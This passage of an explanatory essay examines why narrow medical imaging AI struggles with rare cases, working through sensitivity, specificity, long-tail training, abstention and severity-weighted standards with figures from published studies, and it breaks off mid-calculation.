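# Can narrow medical AI be made reliable enough for rare cases?

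## Narrow medical AI and the problem of rare cases

Narrow medical AI is software that does one medical job, or a few related ones, such as checking photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Current systems rely on deep learning, in which a program adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers on labelled examples are mostly right. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, can work on problems from many domains. Narrow and general-purpose AI differ in degree, which is consistent with the definition of narrow AI on the discussion site LessWrong.

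Most AI that reads medical images is narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, with no sign of a generative model among them. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a typical radiology product looks for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of products to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

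These systems can do very well on ordinary cases and still fail on rare ones. A rare case is a type of case so infrequent that the system saw few or no examples of it in training. It may involve a rare disease, a common disease with an unusual appearance, or a healthy patient with something unusual in the image. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image. Together, rare cases form the "tail", named for the shape of a graph of how often each type of case occurs, which has a few tall bars followed by a long run of very short ones.

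### From image to decision

To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of brightness values. A neural network, the kind of program used in deep learning, runs the grid through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, combines them and passes on the results. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each label the developer has listed. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total (*A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, 2024). If the logits for "normal", "pneumonia" and "tumour" are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

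These probabilities always add up to one across the listed labels. A disease without a label gets no probability, however plainly it shows, and the probability it should have received goes to the listed labels instead. Where one image can show several findings, developers usually have the network score each label separately between 0 and 1, but an unlisted disease still has no score.

To turn scores into decisions, somebody sets a threshold, and the system flags every scan that scores above it and clears the rest. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. At a threshold of 0 the system flags everybody, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0%. Raising the threshold improves specificity at the expense of sensitivity, until at a threshold of 1 the system flags nobody and the two values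 are reversed. *A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy* used a regression model, which is simpler than a neural network. At a threshold of 10%, the model had a sensitivity of 64.3% and a specificity of 86.3%. Raising the threshold to 20% increased the same model's specificity to 95.3% and reduced its sensitivity to 45.2%.

A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the matching specificity and the rule used to set the threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled nine studies with 5,550 cancers and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%, so the software left roughly one in four cancers unflagged. But the studies set their thresholds in different ways. Two chose the threshold that performed best on the same data they used for evaluation, which inflates both measures.

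Someone cleared by the system wants to know how likely that result is to be right. This probability is the negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not have the disease. It depends on the system's sensitivity and specificity, and on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

IDx-DR is a system that reads retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy (the eye damage mentioned above). Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, reports that 198 of the 819 trial patients whose results could be analysed had the disease. The system flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and its specificity was 89.5%. It thus cleared about 581 people, of whom 25 had the disease, for a negative predictive value of about 96%.

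If a disease affects one person in 1,000, then 100 people in a population of 100,000 are ill, and a system with the same sensitivity and specificity misses about 13 of them, one in eight as before. Yet its negative predictive value rises to 99.99%, because it clears some 89,400 people. A program that cleared everyone without looking at any images would reach 99.9%. For a rare disease, negative predictive value can therefore be very high even if a system misses every patient, so sensitivity is the figure to ask for. The same system would also raise about 10,500 false alarms to find 87 people. *Evaluating the Test Characteristics of a Prototype for AI-Assisted Radiographic Detection* describes this effect, in which false positives far outnumber true ones at low prevalence even when a test is accurate.

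### Why training favours common cases

During training, the network receives labelled images and a penalty, called the loss, for each answer. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 87% for the correct label gives a loss of about 0.14, and a probability of 2% gives a loss of about 4. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss across the training set.

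Averaging the loss over all training images hurts rare cases. Suppose five images in a training set of 100,000 show a particular disease. Suppose also that one change to the weights would cut the loss on each of those five by 4, turning bad misses into confident correct detections, but raise the loss on every other image by 0.0003. The loss would fall by a total of 20 on the five images and rise by a total of about 30 on the rest, so the optimiser would not make the change.

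Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, give the extreme example of a classifier that achieves a low error rate by giving every image the majority label. If 99% of scans are normal, this classifier is wrong only 1% of the time but never finds any disease. They also describe how training keeps pushing a rare label's score down, because that label is nearly always the wrong answer.

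More data of the same mix would not remove the preference, because a perfectly trained network would have it too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an image is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by how likely that image would be under that label:

P(label | image) ∝ P(label) × P(image | label)

A certain shadow on a scan might be 100 times more likely to appear with a rare tumour than with a harmless scar, while the scar is 1,000 times as common as the tumour. When the shadow appears, a scar is then ten times as probable as the tumour, so a system that picks the most probable label will call every such shadow a scar. It will be right ten times out of eleven, but it will miss every tumour that looks like this. This choice makes the fewest errors, but it may be medically indefensible because a missed tumour can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

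One alternative is the balanced error, which Menon and colleagues define as the plain average of the error rates on each label:

balanced error = (1/L) × (sum of the error rates on the L labels)

This measure gives every label equal weight, regardless of how many cases it has. With two labels, a classifier that labels everything normal scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The best possible classifier under this measure picks the label that makes the image most likely, regardless of how common that label is, so it would label the shadow a tumour. It would also raise ten false alarms for each tumour it caught. The right measure depends on how harmful a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm, which no training procedure can determine.

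Having few examples of a disease is a separate problem. Five images show only a few of the ways it can look, and weighting them more heavily does not reveal the others. The way developers select training images can make this worse. Works in Progress points out that they tend to keep scans with an unambiguous diagnosis and drop those that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle, which skews performance towards the cases that doctors already find easiest.

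A recent competition shows roughly how much performance drops on rare findings. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave research teams 142,928 chest X-rays with labels drawn from radiology reports, then tested the resulting systems for 30 labels on 1,400 X-rays annotated by radiologists. Most of the leading teams used some correction for the imbalance between common and rare findings. Systems were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks images with a finding above images without it. The runner-up scored 0.736 on common findings (those in more than 10% of images), 0.455 on rare ones (0.1% to 1%) and 0.328 on very rare ones. The sixth-placed entry scored 0.568 on common findings and 0.038 on very rare ones.

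Part of that decline comes from the measure itself, because random guessing earns an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence of the finding, so rare findings start from a lower floor. The winning entry was an exception, scoring 0.826 on very rare findings. That score is uncertain, because a finding present in fewer than one image in 1,000 would appear about once in a test set of this size, and a single film ranked first by chance can produce a perfect score. The winner's overall results also show that a model can rank images well and still make poor decisions. Given a random image with a finding and a random one without, it would score the first higher about 93% of the time, averaged over the labels, yet at the fixed threshold its average sensitivity was only 30%.

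The competition's labels also had no way to record an abnormality outside the 30 categories. An X-ray that showed only such an abnormality was labeled with a row of zeros. Dong and colleagues warn against reading such a row as confirmation that the X-ray is normal. But training on it rewards a network for giving every listed category a low score, and a user who sees only low scores could easily conclude that the X-ray is normal.

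### The arithmetic of the tail

In a hypothetical example, a screening service reads 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 are unusual. The unusual scans fall into 200 kinds, with about five cases of each. The service's narrow system misreads 0.5% of the ordinary scans and 30% of the unusual ones.

| | Ordinary scans | Unusual scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans a year | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
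| Error rate | 0.5% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Errors a year | 495 | 300 | 795 |
| Share of all errors | 62% | 38% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 99.2%, yet the 1% of scans that are unusual account for 38% of the errors. Even if the system got every unusual scan wrong, overall accuracy would only fall to 98.5%.

The example also shows why even a careful developer might neglect the tail. Each unusual kind accounts for about 1.5 errors a year. Reducing the error rate on ordinary scans from 0.5% to 0.4% would remove 99 errors, as many as making the system perfect on 66 of the 200 unusual kinds. A developer trying to raise overall accuracy will therefore work on the ordinary scans. But the table shows only the number of errors, not their severity. A false alarm may lead to an extra appointment, whereas a clinically significant miss, an overlooked finding that would have changed the patient's care, can be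 fatal.

Real rare diseases add up in a similar way. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) used Orphanet, a European database of conditions that affect no more than 5 people in 10,000, to estimate that between 3.5% and 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, has a rare disease at any given time. The estimate leaves out rare cancers and infections, and many diseases without usable figures, so the true number is probably higher. Later figures agree. The Pan American Health Organization's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes* gives over 300 million people and more than 7,000 diseases, and *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, which applies much the same method to one country, gives 4.8%.

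The real tail is far more lopsided than the invented one, though. About 85% of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed affect fewer than one person in a million, while the 149 most common account for roughly 80% of the patients, and 390 diseases account for more than 98%. A developer who covered a few hundred conditions would therefore reach most people with a rare disease. But this does not carry over directly to scans, because many rare diseases never show on an image, and many rare cases, like the surgical staples, involve no rare disease.

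Clinicians are also an imperfect standard of comparison. Patients with rare diseases often wait more than five years for a diagnosis, according to *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026).

### Assistive and autonomous use

How much harm the 300 errors do depends on how the software's output is used. In assistive use, a clinician also reads the scan and makes the decision. In autonomous use, the output takes effect without a clinician reading the case. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which governs how US billing codes describe AI and which the association's coding panel revised in May 2026, uses different categories. It has a middle category, "augmentative", for software that derives a clinically meaningful measurement without interpreting it, and it splits "autonomous" into three levels. At the lowest level, a physician must still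 accept or reject the software's recommendation, so a product can be labelled "autonomous" even though a human makes the final decision.

Every authorised device also has an intended use, which specifies the patients, images and equipment for which it is authorised. Under US regulations, the term refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). IDx-DR is intended only to detect retinopathy that is beyond the mild stage, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using one model of camera. The FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics warns that patients should not rely on the system to detect any other disease, including glaucoma.

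Such a label limits what the maker promises, but some of the diabetic adults who are tested will have something else wrong with their eyes. If the software cannot produce a result, the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, says in its *Indications for Use* that the patient should go to a specialist. If the result is negative, the advice is to come back later for another test, in autonomous use possibly without anyone looking at the photograph in the meantime.

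Some researchers doubt that a narrow system can ever handle the strangest cases, because they think those cases require general reasoning. Hospitals and regulators have a more practical decision to make. The system in the example is right 99.2% of the time but wrong on nearly a third of the unusual scans, and they must decide whether it may act alone and, if so, under what conditions.

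## Which rare cases need general reasoning

The doubt about narrow systems applies far more to some rare cases than to others. Developers can address some by collecting more examples and retraining the system, or by building in abstention, where the system declines to judge a case and refers it to a clinician. Others call for open-ended troubleshooting, in which someone forms a guess about the cause, draws on any knowledge that seems relevant and orders a test to confirm or rule it out. The table sorts rare cases by which of these approaches would work.

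| Type of rare case | Example | More data | Abstention | Open-ended troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease with a label | Melanoma on the sole of the foot | Helps | Useful stopgap | Rarely needed |
| Odd presentation of a common disease | Old bleeding that looks dark on a head scan | Usually helps | Unreliable, as the scan may look normal to the system | Sometimes needed |
| Disease without a label | A mole inside the eye of someone tested for diabetic damage | Helps only with a new label | Works if the system detects something unfamiliar | Often needed to name the disease |
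| Strange input | Surgical staples that look like a haemorrhage | Helps with the commoner kinds | Works if the system detects something unfamiliar | Needed for one-off oddities |
| Answer not in the image | A pink lump that only a biopsy can identify | Does not supply the answer | Works if the system detects its own uncertainty | Needed |

### Five types of rare case

Acral lentiginous melanoma, a skin cancer of the palms, soles and nail beds, is rare, but the label "melanoma" covers it. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) compared software with dermatologists on 653 melanomas, of which 19 were acral. The software detected 17 of the 19 and the dermatologists 16. Nineteen cases are too few to show that the software is better, but it did well on a form that made up only 3% of the melanomas. The obstacle for diseases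 like this is a shortage of examples, and general reasoning would help little.

Unusual presentations of common diseases cause more trouble. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial bleeding detector on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva without showing doctors its output. Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan, while older blood looks darker. Among subdural bleeds, which collect between the brain and its outer covering, the software found 34 of 53 fresh ones but only 2 of 8 old ones, while radiology residents found all 8 old ones. Old blood looks fairly regular, so more training examples should help. Abstention is less promising, because the software may not distinguish a scan with a dark bleed from a normal one.

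Symptoms, like images, can mislead. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers and report that up to about 30% of presentations in internal medicine may be atypical, such as a heart attack without chest pain. In one study they reviewed, doctors misdiagnosed 57% of patients whose heart trouble appeared mainly as throat discomfort. The hardest pattern in the review involves "chameleon" features, which are textbook signs of some other disease. More training examples may not help a model distinguish two diseases that present alike, in which case the patient needs another test.

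More images of the kind the developer already has will not help a system detect a disease it has no label for. The first systems for diabetic eye damage generally learned from photographs of diabetic patients, according to *Towards population-independent, multi-disease detection in fundus photographs* (2023). Such a system cannot report a naevus, a mole at the back of the eye that occasionally turns cancerous. A developer can add the label, though. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) describes a retinal system, UPRETINA, that checks for five conditions, including naevi. Without the label, the best outcome is that the system refers the photograph to a specialist.

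Strange inputs are one type of out-of-distribution input, meaning input that differs in kind from the system's training data. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) distinguishes unrelated images (a wrist X-ray given to a chest model), badly prepared ones (a blurred X-ray, or one taken from the side) and images of a type left out when the training data was selected. A scan with surgical staples can be sharp and show the right body part, so it would pass an image-quality check. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly and colleagues, 2023) describes two patients in whom software wrongly reported fresh bleeding after surgery.

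Scans like these are not very rare. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (2023), 45 of 527 consecutive head scans (8.5%) showed earlier neurosurgery. Of these, 20 also showed bleeding, compared with 59 of the other 482. Patients who have had neurosurgery are more likely to be bleeding, so a developer cannot just teach the software to ignore bright material after an operation. The software could abstain on all of these scans, but it would then refer about one scan in twelve. Training it on more postoperative scans would be better, and there are enough such patients to supply them.

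Some inputs that look strange to a person also don't make the software perform worse. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (2023) tested another bleeding detector on 435 head scans and found no relevant difference in performance on scans with artefacts, old brain damage or poor positioning.

In the last type, the image does not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Amelanotic melanoma, which accounts for 1–8% of melanomas, lacks the dark pigment that usually makes melanoma recognizable. *Amelanotic Nodular Melanoma Over the Knee Region* (2025), a case report, warns that examining the skin by eye may not be enough and that an accurate diagnosis depends on examining and staining tissue. Algorithms also do worse on this form, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (2024). More photographs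 might improve the guess, but they cannot replace a biopsy.

The missing information is often more mundane. Seth (2026), a radiologist employed by the AI company Rad AI, points out in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that radiologists interpret a finding in light of the patient's history, symptoms and previous scans. If a shadow on the lung could be a scar or a tumour, an X-ray from ten years ago showing the same shadow would strongly suggest a scar, but somebody has to think of looking for that X-ray.

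### The argument against narrow systems

Several writers have made parts of an argument that narrow systems can never be enough. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Rare cases are too varied for a system to learn them from examples.
2. Handling them takes knowledge from outside the task.
3. Narrow systems lack that knowledge.
4. Safe use requires handling them.

If all four premises hold, no narrow system is safe to use, however well it does on ordinary cases.

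### Whether examples can cover the tail

In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (Nautilus, 2017), an extract from his book of the same name, the computer scientist Hector Levesque argues that examples cannot cover the rarest cases. He describes an "engineering strategy" in which developers handle the most common cases, then slightly less common ones, and stop once the system copes with perhaps 99.9% of them. He thinks this works for something like learning to walk, but fails where extremely rare events together matter a great deal, because developers may never see them.

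Levesque illustrates this with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers. Nearly all are small, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion each, which brings the true average to 100,000. Someone who draws ten numbers gets an average of 100. By the thousandth draw, a value of 1 million has raised the average to about 1,000. By the millionth, a value of 10 billion has raised it to 10,000, where it stays for a billion draws. Then one of the 1,000 largest numbers appears and the average jumps to 100,000. Suppose each number is the yearly death toll from a new technology meant to fix a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. Someone who relied on a billion simulations would wrongly recommend the technology, because the average toll would be 10,000 when the true average is 100,000.

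The example depends on the giants, which medicine mostly lacks. A misread scan harms one patient, so no single case can outweigh a billion others, and a large enough test will give a fair estimate of the total harm from rare cases. In the imaginary screening service, a year's scans would reveal about 300 errors on unusual cases, but they would provide much less information about any one of the 200 kinds, with about five scans of each. Harm is also less limited than this suggests, because one fault in widely used software can cause the same error in thousands of patients. Works in Progress reports that malpractice insurers worry about this.

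In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, imagines a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a failure. He counts 100⁶, or a trillion, distinct places where something can go wrong. If the order of the six does not matter and none repeats, there are about 1.2 billion, which is still too many to work through one by one. Fixing problems as they come up would barely reduce the total, because each is rare and fixing one does not fix the others.

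Commenters on the essay objected that a large number of possible failures does not make failure likely. They argued that the overall failure rate only has to fall below the level a particular use requires, and that ordinary testing and fixing can achieve this in some domains. This seems right for much of medicine. As the Orphanet figures showed, a few hundred diseases account for nearly everyone with a rare disease. Atypical presentations also recur, and Harada and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors who know the specific patterns make fewer mistakes. Doctors can learn such patterns from examples, and a network can too if it has enough of them.

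The set of rare cases that narrow systems can't handle also keeps shrinking. Much of the progress in AI has consisted of ever rarer kinds of case becoming routine, and narrow systems can now handle many cases that were beyond them a decade ago. *Ocular biomarkers* (2024) recounts that regulators first approved an autonomous retinal system in 2018, for one disease. UPRETINA now covers five conditions, and Works in Progress mentions companies whose models can detect hundreds of diseases across several types of scan.

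Narrow medical AI learns the more common of the rare cases first, because they have enough patients to learn from. The cases that remain are more unusual on average. A better image model also can't help when nobody has taken the biopsy it would need to read. So the claim that rare cases are too varied to learn is false for a large share of them, but probably true for one-off cases.

### Knowledge from outside the task

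In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) describes how people build a picture of the world from their senses (bottom-up reasoning) and fill in the gaps from experience and expectation (top-down reasoning). A driver who sees a lane marking half covered in snow, for example, infers where the rest of it runs. Cummings argued that machine learning had only bottom-up reasoning. It did well at skills such as keeping a car in its lane, but poorly where uncertainty was high and the situation called for judgment. She doubted that more examples would close the gap, since each new sensor or condition would need its own data.

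Her distinction fits the staples well. Recognising a bright patch is a skill, while realising that the patient had an operation last week, and that metal causes streaks, takes knowledge about surgery and scanners. But the knowledge needed in a particular case can be quite limited. A developer who has heard about the staples can add postoperative scans to the training data or give the system the patient's surgical record. An earlier X-ray can likewise become a second input. Only the cases that no developer anticipated require general reasoning from the system itself. According to Penguin Random House's summary of his book, Levesque wanted programs to handle such cases, like a washed-out bridge, by using background knowledge represented in symbols.

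Narrow systems lack broad background knowledge almost by definition, but it is harder to say how many of their errors come from this. In Geneva, the residents found 96.4% of the bleeds, while the software found 84% and raised far more false alarms. Some of the false alarms, such as those from calcium deposits and surgical material, look like failures to understand the scene. But many of the bleeds the software missed were only 2–5 mm thick, and seeing a thin bleed is a matter of perception. The software also flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds that the residents missed despite their general knowledge.

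Radiologists could remain in demand even if narrow systems handled rare cases perfectly, so the continuing demand doesn't show that these systems lack something essential. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Deena Mousa, who wrote the Works in Progress article, gives three explanations for the demand, and only the first concerns rare cases. First, the tools do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, and most can only find abnormalities that are common in their training data. Second, regulators and insurers are reluctant to accept software that works alone. Third, radiologists do much besides reading images, which took up only 36% of their time in a 2012 study at three hospitals. One reader objected that the study counted meals as part of the working day.

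### Noticing a case and passing it on

Safe use may only require the system to detect cases that are beyond it and pass them on, as family doctors do when they refer patients to specialists. The premise that it must handle rare cases itself is therefore the weakest in the argument. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022), a commercial system ranked 26th for overall accuracy in a mock radiology exam, but it came close to the radiologists on the films it could interpret. Such a system could be useful if it reliably left the other films alone. Detecting cases beyond the system's ability is easier than diagnosing every unusual case, but it is still difficult. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) found that the best detection methods for everyday photographs are likely to do worse on medical images.

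Wentworth argues in *Value of the Long Tail* (2020) that automation loses most of its value if it has to pass some cases on to a human. He imagines a self-driving car that needs a human to step in to prevent an accident on one trip in 100. He guesses that such a car would provide less than 10% of the value of a fully self-driving one, and perhaps less than 1%, because most of the value lies in freeing the driver's time and somebody would still have to sit behind the wheel on every trip.

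His other example comes from a mortgage start-up where he worked. The company expected to automate at least 90% of the conditions for approving a loan, weighted by frequency, and this proved about right. Each oddity was uncommon, but most loans had at least one, such as an applicant who received alimony, a former spouse on the title, or a roof under repair. If there are 20 possible oddities and each independently affects 5% of loans, 64% of loans will have at least one. Once a human had to look at an application, the company could no longer offer meaningful instant approval, so most of the benefit of automation was lost.

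*Workflows and Automation*, an economics working paper, models a similar pattern in jobs where doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more.

Wentworth thinks this problem arises mainly when mistakes are serious enough to need human oversight and one person cannot oversee many tasks at once. The human may have to react too quickly, as in a car or when a borrower expects an instant answer. Or the human may need the whole context to deal with any part of the case, as with mortgage rules that depend on one another, so automating part of it saves little work.

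Neither reason applies to screening for diabetic eye damage. A photograph can usually wait for a specialist, who can judge it without seeing other patients' photographs. If a system reads 100,000 images and refers 5,000, clinicians read 95% fewer images. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) argues that a tool can automate a task or collaborate with an expert on it, but cannot do both at once. A system that abstains avoids this problem by working alone on some cases and leaving the rest entirely to people.

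A tool may answer its one question about a CT scan of the chest or abdomen perfectly, but if the scan could show trouble in dozens of other places, a radiologist still has to read it. Most of the labour saving then disappears, even if the tool never meets a case it cannot handle. A narrow system can therefore save a great deal of labour when its question is the only one that needs answering, but much less when that question is part of a larger reading.

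Referral also changes the work of the clinicians who receive the cases. *A Mature Role for Automation* (2013), a blog post on software operations, describes the "left-over principle", under which people do whatever the machine cannot, including tasks "too complex, too rare or too irregular to automate". In medicine, clinicians would then see mostly hard cases and lose much of the practice with ordinary ones that helps them recognise when something looks wrong.

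## How reliable a clinical system must be

Before a hospital lets software clear patients, someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable and how severe they can be. There are several possible standards, and a system can meet one but fail another. The software could be required to do at least as well as the clinicians it replaces, to stay within an absolute limit on harm whatever clinicians achieve, or to introduce no new kind of severe error, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

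### How often clinicians are wrong

Published error rates for radiologists range from a few percent to about a third. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review, gives an average of 3–5% in day-to-day work and 30% in retrospective studies. Much of the difference probably comes from which scans the researchers counted. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists erred on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, but on only about 4% of the mix of normal and abnormal films in a typical practice. The same radiologists could produce both figures, because if one film in ten is abnormal and they miss a third of those, they are wrong on 3.3% of all films, plus any false alarms.

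Hindsight also inflates the count. The review describes a 1993 study of mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they read the images blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings.

Radiologists detect critical findings more reliably than abnormalities in general. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Danish radiologists identified 72.3% of abnormal chest X-rays and 93.5% of those with critical findings, missing 39 of 597 critical films. Software tested in the same study caught 99.8% of the critical films but cleared only 28% of the normal ones.

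Outside radiology, *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7% of visits to US emergency departments involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious, preventable harm as a result. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of 347 patients (15%) had a diagnostic error, and five of them suffered major harm. National totals are far less certain. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2024) note that earlier estimates of serious harm from misdiagnosis in the United States ranged from 40,000 to 4 million cases a year.

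The same research team estimated an average error rate of 11% across diseases, according to *New Report Measures Scope of Damage From Medical Mistakes*. But the rate was 1.5% for heart attack, 17.5% for stroke and 62% for spinal abscess, an uncommon infection that can paralyse. Software only as accurate as doctors at diagnosing spinal abscess would miss most cases.

### As good as the clinicians

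The main argument for comparing software with clinicians is that if it misses fewer sick people than doctors do, keeping it out of use also leads to deaths. The comparison is fairly easy to make because both can read the same scans. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose that software that reports chest X-rays on its own should be "non-inferior" to British standards for human reporting. But in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents thought screening software would have to beat the average specialist.

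Software passes a non-inferiority test if it is worse than clinicians by no more than a margin fixed in advance. It can therefore pass despite failing completely on a rare disease. Suppose the test allows a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity, and one form of cancer makes up 3% of all cases. Software that matches clinicians on everything else and misses every case of that form loses at most three points, so it passes.

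Misses can also do different amounts of harm even when their number is the same. Plesner, Müller and colleagues examined this in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), with 1,961 chest X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of them "remarkable", meaning abnormal, and 730 "unremarkable". The original radiology reports had missed 158 of the 1,231, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers then set the threshold of a commercial AI product so that it also missed 158. Another radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether the software or the report had made it. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the definitions.

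| Grade of miss | What the radiologist would have done | Software | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Call the referring doctor, check the patient's file or ask for follow-up imaging | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | Report the finding and expect action | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | Report the finding and expect no action | 80 | 100 |
| Total | | 158 | 158 |

The abstract's figures for critical misses, 2.2% for the software and 1.1% for the reports, are shares of all 1,231 abnormal films. As shares of the misses, they are 17% and 9%. Louis Plesner, the lead author, suggests that radiologists made milder mistakes because they interpret a finding in light of the patient's situation, which the software did not do. The software needed a sensitivity of about 95.4% to bring its critical misses down to the reports' level. A hospital that set it only to match the reports' sensitivity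 of 87.2% would have had roughly twice as many critical misses as with the reports.

### Weighting misses by severity

One remedy is to weight each miss by its severity and compare the totals. If a critical miss counts ten times as much as a clinically significant one, and an insignificant miss counts as zero, the software in the Danish study scores 321 and the reports 184. By this measure, the software does about 75% more harm with the same number of misses. These weights are invented, and any real ones would be open to dispute, but plain sensitivity also applies weights, because it counts a missed tumour and a missed harmless scar equally.

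Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) argue in *The Average Patient Fallacy* that medical AI built for average performance favours common presentations over rare ones that may be more dangerous. They want developers to report a "rare case performance gap", the difference between performance on common and on rare presentations. In the imaginary screening service described earlier, this gap is 29.5 percentage points. They also want developers to check separately whether the system's stated probabilities are accurate for rare cases, and to penalise errors on rare but severe conditions more heavily in training. Clinicians and ethicists would set these penalties through structured deliberation.

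The performance gap between common and rare cases is worth reporting, but it would make a poor target on its own, because a developer could close it by making the system worse on common cases. CLAI's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a plainer account from the same research group, calls classical machine learning "unapologetically utilitarian" for sacrificing rare cases to overall performance. This seems unfair to utilitarians, who would count a death as far worse than a wasted appointment, whereas plain accuracy gives both errors equal weight. Weighting errors by severity therefore addresses much of the complaint while still using an average. It helps less when a disease is so rare that even a heavy weight hardly changes the total. Patients with such a disease need either a separate minimum standard for how well the system handles it or a system that refers them.

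### The price of a stricter target

Plesner and colleagues also measured how many more normal films radiologists would have to read in exchange for higher sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Abnormal films missed, of 1,231 | Normal films cleared, of 730 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | About 25 | 385 | 52.7% |
| 99.0% | About 12 | 344 | 47.1% |
| 99.9% | About 1 | 179 | 24.5% |

The number of extra readings needed to avoid each miss rises steeply with sensitivity. Going from 98% to 99% sensitivity requires radiologists to read 41 more normal films to avoid about 12 misses, or roughly three extra readings per miss avoided. Going from 99% to 99.9% requires 165 more readings to avoid about 11 misses, or 15 per miss avoided. Fifteen extra readings are worthwhile to catch a tumour but hard to justify for an old scar, so the right threshold again depends on severity.

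A stricter threshold does not prevent every miss. According to RSNA, when set to 98% sensitivity, the software missed a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, but it caught the tumour at 99%. It missed a faint rib fracture at every threshold, and the radiology report did not mention the fracture either.

This study was retrospective, and Plesner called for a prospective one before widespread use. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, have since run a silent trial, in which the software's output was recorded but not acted on, at five NHS hospital sites in the UK. Over 12 months, a commercial product assessed 63,083 chest X-rays and achieved a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 35%. The comparison with Denmark is loose, because the British trial compared the software with radiologists' reports, while the Danish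 study used a fresh reading by two specialists. Still, the Danish figures might have led a hospital to expect too large a reduction in its workload.

### An absolute limit on harm

A limit on harm might allow, say, one clinically significant miss per 1,000 patients. Software would have to meet that limit even on tasks that doctors do badly. A health service could also use the limit to estimate the total harm across all its hospitals.

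Such a limit needs a carefully chosen denominator. Storey and colleagues found 31 clinically significant misses, which they report as 0.05% of all the X-rays, or about one in 2,000. That rate would meet the limit. But the software would have acted alone only on the 12,422 X-rays it called normal, and the miss rate among those was 0.25%, or one in 400, which would exceed it. The true number of misses is probably higher than 31, because experts reviewed only the cases in which the software and the report disagreed, so a finding that both had missed would not have been counted.

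Counting misses per person cleared is another way of stating negative predictive value, so it has the weakness described earlier, and the disease need not even be very rare. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease, a prevalence of 1%, and that a test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. The test finds 50 of the 100 sick people. It clears the other 50, along with 8,910 of the 9,900 healthy people:

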